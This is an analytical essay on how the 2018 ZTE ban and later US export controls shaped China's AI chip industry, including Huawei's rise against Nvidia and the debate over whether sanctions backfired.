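In June 2026 SMIC finished buying the 49 percent of its Beijing plant that it did not already own. It paid the five other shareholders, including the Big Fund, with new SMIC shares worth 40.6 billion yuan ($6 billion). The deal made the Big Fund SMIC's third-largest shareholder, according to *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026). The fund remained invested in SMIC, but through listed shares, which are easier to sell than its stake in the unlisted plant.

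## From the ZTE ban to Chinese AI chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that the company held about 95 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, before US export controls shut it out (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, Associated Press, 2026). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share was 34 percent and Huawei's was 28 percent (*Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, TechNode, 2026). The ZTE ban gave Chinese leaders a reason to prepare for such a cutoff. But the main Chinese AI chip projects grew out of work that began before the ban, and later US restrictions did more than the ban to bring them customers.

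### The argument for April 2018

On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and of the tools for making them, to all of China. Beijing's response looked mild for months. Gregory Allen of CSIS argued in 2023 that this was because much of it had begun in 2018, after the ZTE ban. One American official told him that on a scale of one to ten, China's effort to remove US technology from its chip supply was "already an eleven" before the 2022 controls.

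Allen's first piece of evidence is that the Chinese government began commissioning research into its technological weaknesses. He cites the newspaper series on 35 chokepoints, seven of them involving chips. The series does not show that leaders ordered the research because of ZTE. He adds that the phrase "key and core technologies are controlled by others" became common in speeches and state media after April 2018, but Xi had given the same warning in 2016.

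In November 2018, Tan Tieniu, deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, named ZTE in a talk on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Tan said the ban on the company showed why China needed its own core electronic components, high-end general-purpose chips and basic software, and urged the country to learn from "this disaster." The talk is direct evidence that the ban had entered official discussion of AI. But the remedy Tan proposed was older than the ban, since a state research program dating from 2006 covered the same three items.

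Later in 2018, Xi said that protectionism was "forcing us to travel the road of self-reliance," a phrase that state media cut from their international editions. He was blaming the wider trade conflict, of which ZTE was only one part.

Allen's third piece of evidence is that Chinese technology companies, with heavy state financing, began stockpiling chips and chipmaking machines far beyond their current needs. Foreign suppliers called these purchases "non-market demand." Stockpiling was a natural response to ZTE's crisis, since a company with large reserves can keep working while governments negotiate, but it was an equally natural response to the restrictions on Huawei a year later.

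In July 2020 the State Council issued Document No. 8, which exempted most chip companies from most import duties and corporate profit taxes, for up to ten years in some sectors. It let favored companies import equipment that they "must temporarily import," which implies that foreign machines were a stopgap. The scholars Tai Ming Cheung, Barry Naughton and Eric Hagt concluded that the government had "essentially advocated unlimited support" for chip projects. Chip makers had already been able to claim shorter tax exemptions since January 2018. The document appeared 27 months after the ZTE ban but only two months after Washington moved to cut Huawei off from foreign foundries, so the move against Huawei is the more likely immediate cause.

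Allen writes that ZTE was "not the sole factor." His evidence supports the narrower claim that Chinese leaders expected harsher American measures and began preparing for them before 2022. This affects how to judge the later controls, because if China was going to replace American chips no matter what, the United States gave up little by restricting them, and its remaining task was to make the effort fail. Allen attributes this reasoning to the Biden administration.

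April 2018 may also be too late a starting point. The Commerce Department first restricted exports to ZTE in March 2016, over the same Iranian sales, then suspended the restrictions while the case continued. RANE's *U.S. Tech Restrictions Will Strengthen Beijing's Resolve* (2016) predicted that they would reinforce China's existing drive to do without foreign components. Xi gave his speech on core technology six weeks after the restrictions were imposed. The timing does not prove that the ZTE case influenced the speech, but the two cannot be assumed to be wholly unrelated.

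### Why private companies began to buy Chinese

Allen's argument is mainly about the state. In *China's Sputnik Moment* (2021), the technology analyst Dan Wang explained why private companies changed course. The government had wanted self-sufficiency for decades, he wrote, but China's most successful technology companies were private and wanted the best parts on the market. A Huawei phone had a Chinese-designed processor but otherwise used about as much American hardware as an iPhone.

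Gao Xudong, a researcher at Tsinghua University, said in 2017 that the market, rather than talent or capital, was the biggest obstacle to indigenous innovation, because even a good Chinese product would fail without buyers. Majalla's *Why Blacklisting Huawei Could Backfire*, which quotes him, adds that China's largest technology companies preferred lucrative consumer services to the core technologies the state valued. Four days after Ross announced the ZTE ban, the *Global Times* wrote that the Chinese system had not yet formed "a key driving force" for chips, according to Firstpost's *China will consider accelerating its chip making technologies*.

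In Wang's account, American sanctions supplied that force. A company that can no longer buy an American part must turn to a Chinese supplier it would once have rejected. Its orders bring the supplier money and technical advice that help it improve. Wang compared Huawei to NASA in the 1960s, which paid high prices for early integrated circuits because it needed them to reach the moon.

The ZTE ban was too short to have this effect directly, since the company could buy American parts again after 88 days. It could still have influenced companies that feared being next, as Gree's executive said it did. Wang's evidence comes from a series of cases, above all Huawei but also ZTE, Fujian Jinhua and SMIC, so his essay is better support for the effect of repeated sanctions than for the effect of the first.

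### Which AI chips came before the ban

The dates of the main projects limit how much of Chinese AI chip design the ban could have started.

| Company | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | Founded in 2016; Huawei used its AI design in a 2017 phone processor | Launched a data-center chip in May 2018 |
| Baidu | Had built AI accelerators from programmable chips since 2011 | Announced its Kunlun chip in July 2018 |
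| Huawei | Sold phones with an AI processor from 2017 | Announced its Ascend chips in October 2018 |
| Alibaba | Had researchers working on an AI chip | Created its chip unit, T-Head, in September 2018 and launched a data-center chip a year later |

Engineers usually need well over a year to design an advanced chip, and a foundry needs months more to make the first samples. Cambricon and Baidu therefore could not have started their 2018 chips in response to the ban, and Huawei almost certainly did not. Alibaba disclosed its AI chip research, and its purchase of the chip designer C-Sky, within days of the ban, too soon for either to be a reaction. BloombergQuint's *How the U.S. Ban Against ZTE Could Backfire* noted that Huawei, Xiaomi and ZTE were already developing their own chips.

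These companies also had commercial reasons. An internet company that buys processors in large numbers can save money by designing its own, and Google had revealed in 2016 that it ran its services on AI chips it had designed.

The ban could have helped the projects grow once they had started. Alibaba formed T-Head five months later, when a separate chip unit was easier to justify. The chief executive of Kneron, an AI chip startup that was also founded before the ban, reported a jump in investors' interest in May 2018. This suggests that the ban made it easier for existing companies to raise money.

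Chinese companies designed these early data-center chips but still relied on foreign companies to make them. TSMC manufactured the chips for Cambricon, Huawei and Alibaba, and Samsung made Baidu's.

### What the later restrictions added

The United States used that weakness against Huawei. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, requiring suppliers to get a license to sell it American technology. Huawei could still send its chip designs to TSMC for manufacturing. In 2020 the department blocked this with a rule, written for Huawei alone, that covered goods foreign companies made with American technology, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. By 2021, Wang wrote, Huawei was relying on shrinking stockpiles and had turned to less profitable work such as car parts and technology for fish farms.

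This was a more serious blow to AI chips than the ZTE ban. ZTE had lost access to parts it bought from other companies, while Huawei lost access to the factory that made the chips it designed itself, so designing chips in China had not protected it.

The U.S. export controls of October 2022 extended the problem to the whole country. According to CSIS, earlier rules had let China advance as long as it stayed behind the United States. The new rules set fixed performance limits, so that the gap would widen as the rest of the world advanced. They also restricted the tools needed to make processors at 16 nanometers or smaller. Japan and the Netherlands adopted related controls in March 2023.

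These measures blocked Nvidia's best products, which gave Chinese AI chip designers customers who had previously had little reason to buy from them. But the measures also blocked chipmaking tools, which limited how many chips those designers could get made.

Allen expected the limit on tools to be severe. He argued that China would have to master every step of production at once, because a single missing machine makes the others nearly useless. But he underestimated what SMIC could do with imported machines. Within months of his report, Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometer processor that SMIC had made. SMIC still depended on foreign equipment to make it, which is consistent with Allen's larger point that China was far from making advanced chips entirely on its own.

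Xi called for self-reliance in AI at a Politburo study session on the technology in April 2025. He urged a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software to build AI systems that China controls. He had made similar calls on chips and software before ZTE's 2018 crisis, but AI was now the main purpose.

The Chinese government then began to limit Nvidia's sales itself. President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's advanced chips, which American controls had held up. By then Beijing was encouraging companies to use domestic chips instead, the Associated Press reported. Beijing also requires Chinese companies to get approval before they import the Nvidia chips that Washington permits, according to 劉 (2026), in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*. Part of Nvidia's decline in China is therefore due to Chinese policy, and lifting the American controls would not necessarily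 reverse it.

### Chinese AI chips in late 2026

According to the research firm IDC, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, down 44 percent from a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. TechNode lists the next suppliers as Alibaba's T-Head with 7 percent of the market, Cambricon with 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin with 4 and Hygon with 3. Together with Huawei, these companies had 47 percent. IDC also tracks six smaller Chinese suppliers, so the domestic share was probably about half. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) put it slightly higher.

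Counting chips makes the Chinese suppliers look stronger than they are. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, according to *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026). Even if every chip Huawei shipped in those six months had been an Ascend 950, they would have matched only about 286,000 H100s. We cannot do a similar calculation for Nvidia because IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it had counted, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

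The worldwide gap is much larger. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, Stan reported. China Money Network reported in *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026) that the United States holds about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power. The outlet also expects Huawei's chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion.

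Manufacturing is the main constraint, since China still lacks the most advanced chipmaking equipment. Huawei compensates by linking many weaker processors into one large system. This can produce a powerful computer, but it takes more chips to do the same work, which puts more pressure on the foundries.

Software is another obstacle. Developers have written much of the world's AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a company that switches to Ascend must adapt and retune its code. *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that the company's goal in computing was to "become Nvidia." He expected rapid changes in AI to weaken CUDA's dominance. As a competitor, Huawei has reason to hope for this, but a shift to new kinds of models would force Nvidia's customers to rewrite some of their code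 anyway.

Chinese companies have trained large models on domestic chips. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a model with 718 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Huawei had an unusual advantage because its engineers could change both the chips and the software. It has since worked with other developers, including DeepSeek, to adapt their models to Ascend. Adapting a finished model to run on a chip is easier than training a new one, because training requires thousands of processors to work together for weeks. According to Li's headline, the most advanced training is reserved for Nvidia chips.

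Many Chinese developers had kept access to Nvidia's chips by using some smuggled into China and renting others in data centers just outside it, as Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*. On November 16, 2026, the United States moved to restrict the rentals. If the rule works, Chinese developers will have less computing power and demand for Huawei's chips will rise, as happened in 2022.

### The dispute over whether the controls backfired

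Some Americans predicted in 2018 that the ZTE ban would strengthen Chinese suppliers. CSIS's *ZTE and Building America’s Competitors*, published a week after the ban, said ZTE deserved punishment but predicted that the order would reinforce Beijing's wish to replace American companies and cause those companies to lose market share permanently. James Lewis, who had once led the Commerce Department's work on national security in high-tech trade with China, gave a similar warning in Axios' *ZTE sanctions might strengthen Chinese tech* (2018).

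Huawei's leaders now say the same of the later restrictions. In June 2026 its chairman, Xu Zhijun, said American sanctions had unintentionally strengthened China's chip industry, according to *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China’s massive semiconductor supply chain* (2026). That autumn the company's founder, Ren Zhengfei, asked *The New York Times* to "pass on our thanks" to Trump. Both men have an interest in presenting the sanctions as a failure, as does Huang, who says they forced Nvidia to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei.

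*Backfire* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, estimates that American companies lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. It also cites Huawei's claim that by 2023 it had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards. The lost sales were a cost to the United States. The replaced parts show that Huawei became less dependent on American suppliers, but not that its products became better than they would have been with the original parts.

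Much of the dispute comes from treating self-reliance and technological strength as the same thing. Sanctions can increase the share of chips that China makes for itself while reducing its total computing power. With free access to foreign tools, SMIC could have bought the most advanced lithography machines, Huawei could have stayed with TSMC, and Chinese AI developers could have bought Nvidia's best chips. They would probably have more computing power today and fewer domestic suppliers. The smuggling supports this view, because companies would not take such risks if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful as Nvidia's.

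The longer term is harder to judge. Wang predicted in 2021 that within a decade China would be more advanced under the controls than it would have been without them. Huawei has grown as he expected, but its output is still small compared with Nvidia's, and his forecast has not yet come true. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares today's controls with Western controls on the Soviet Union. It argues that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies but could not spread them through its economy or turn them into products, whereas Chinese companies can. If so, controls may give the United States less time than they did in the Cold War.

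Patent data give some evidence about innovation more broadly. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications before and after the American restrictions, in technologies they affected and technologies they did not. This difference-in-differences method removes trends that all fields share. American applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in the restricted fields relative to the others, while applications there from Chinese inventors and from other countries did not fall significantly. The restrictions therefore seem to have reduced the American technology reaching China without reducing Chinese innovation.

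The same study found that Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad, possibly because a shrinking American market gave exporters less reason to innovate. Neither result fits a simple backfire, which would predict a rise in Chinese patenting. The data also compare whole fields of technology, so they cannot show whether a sanctioned company such as Huawei innovated more than a similar unsanctioned one.
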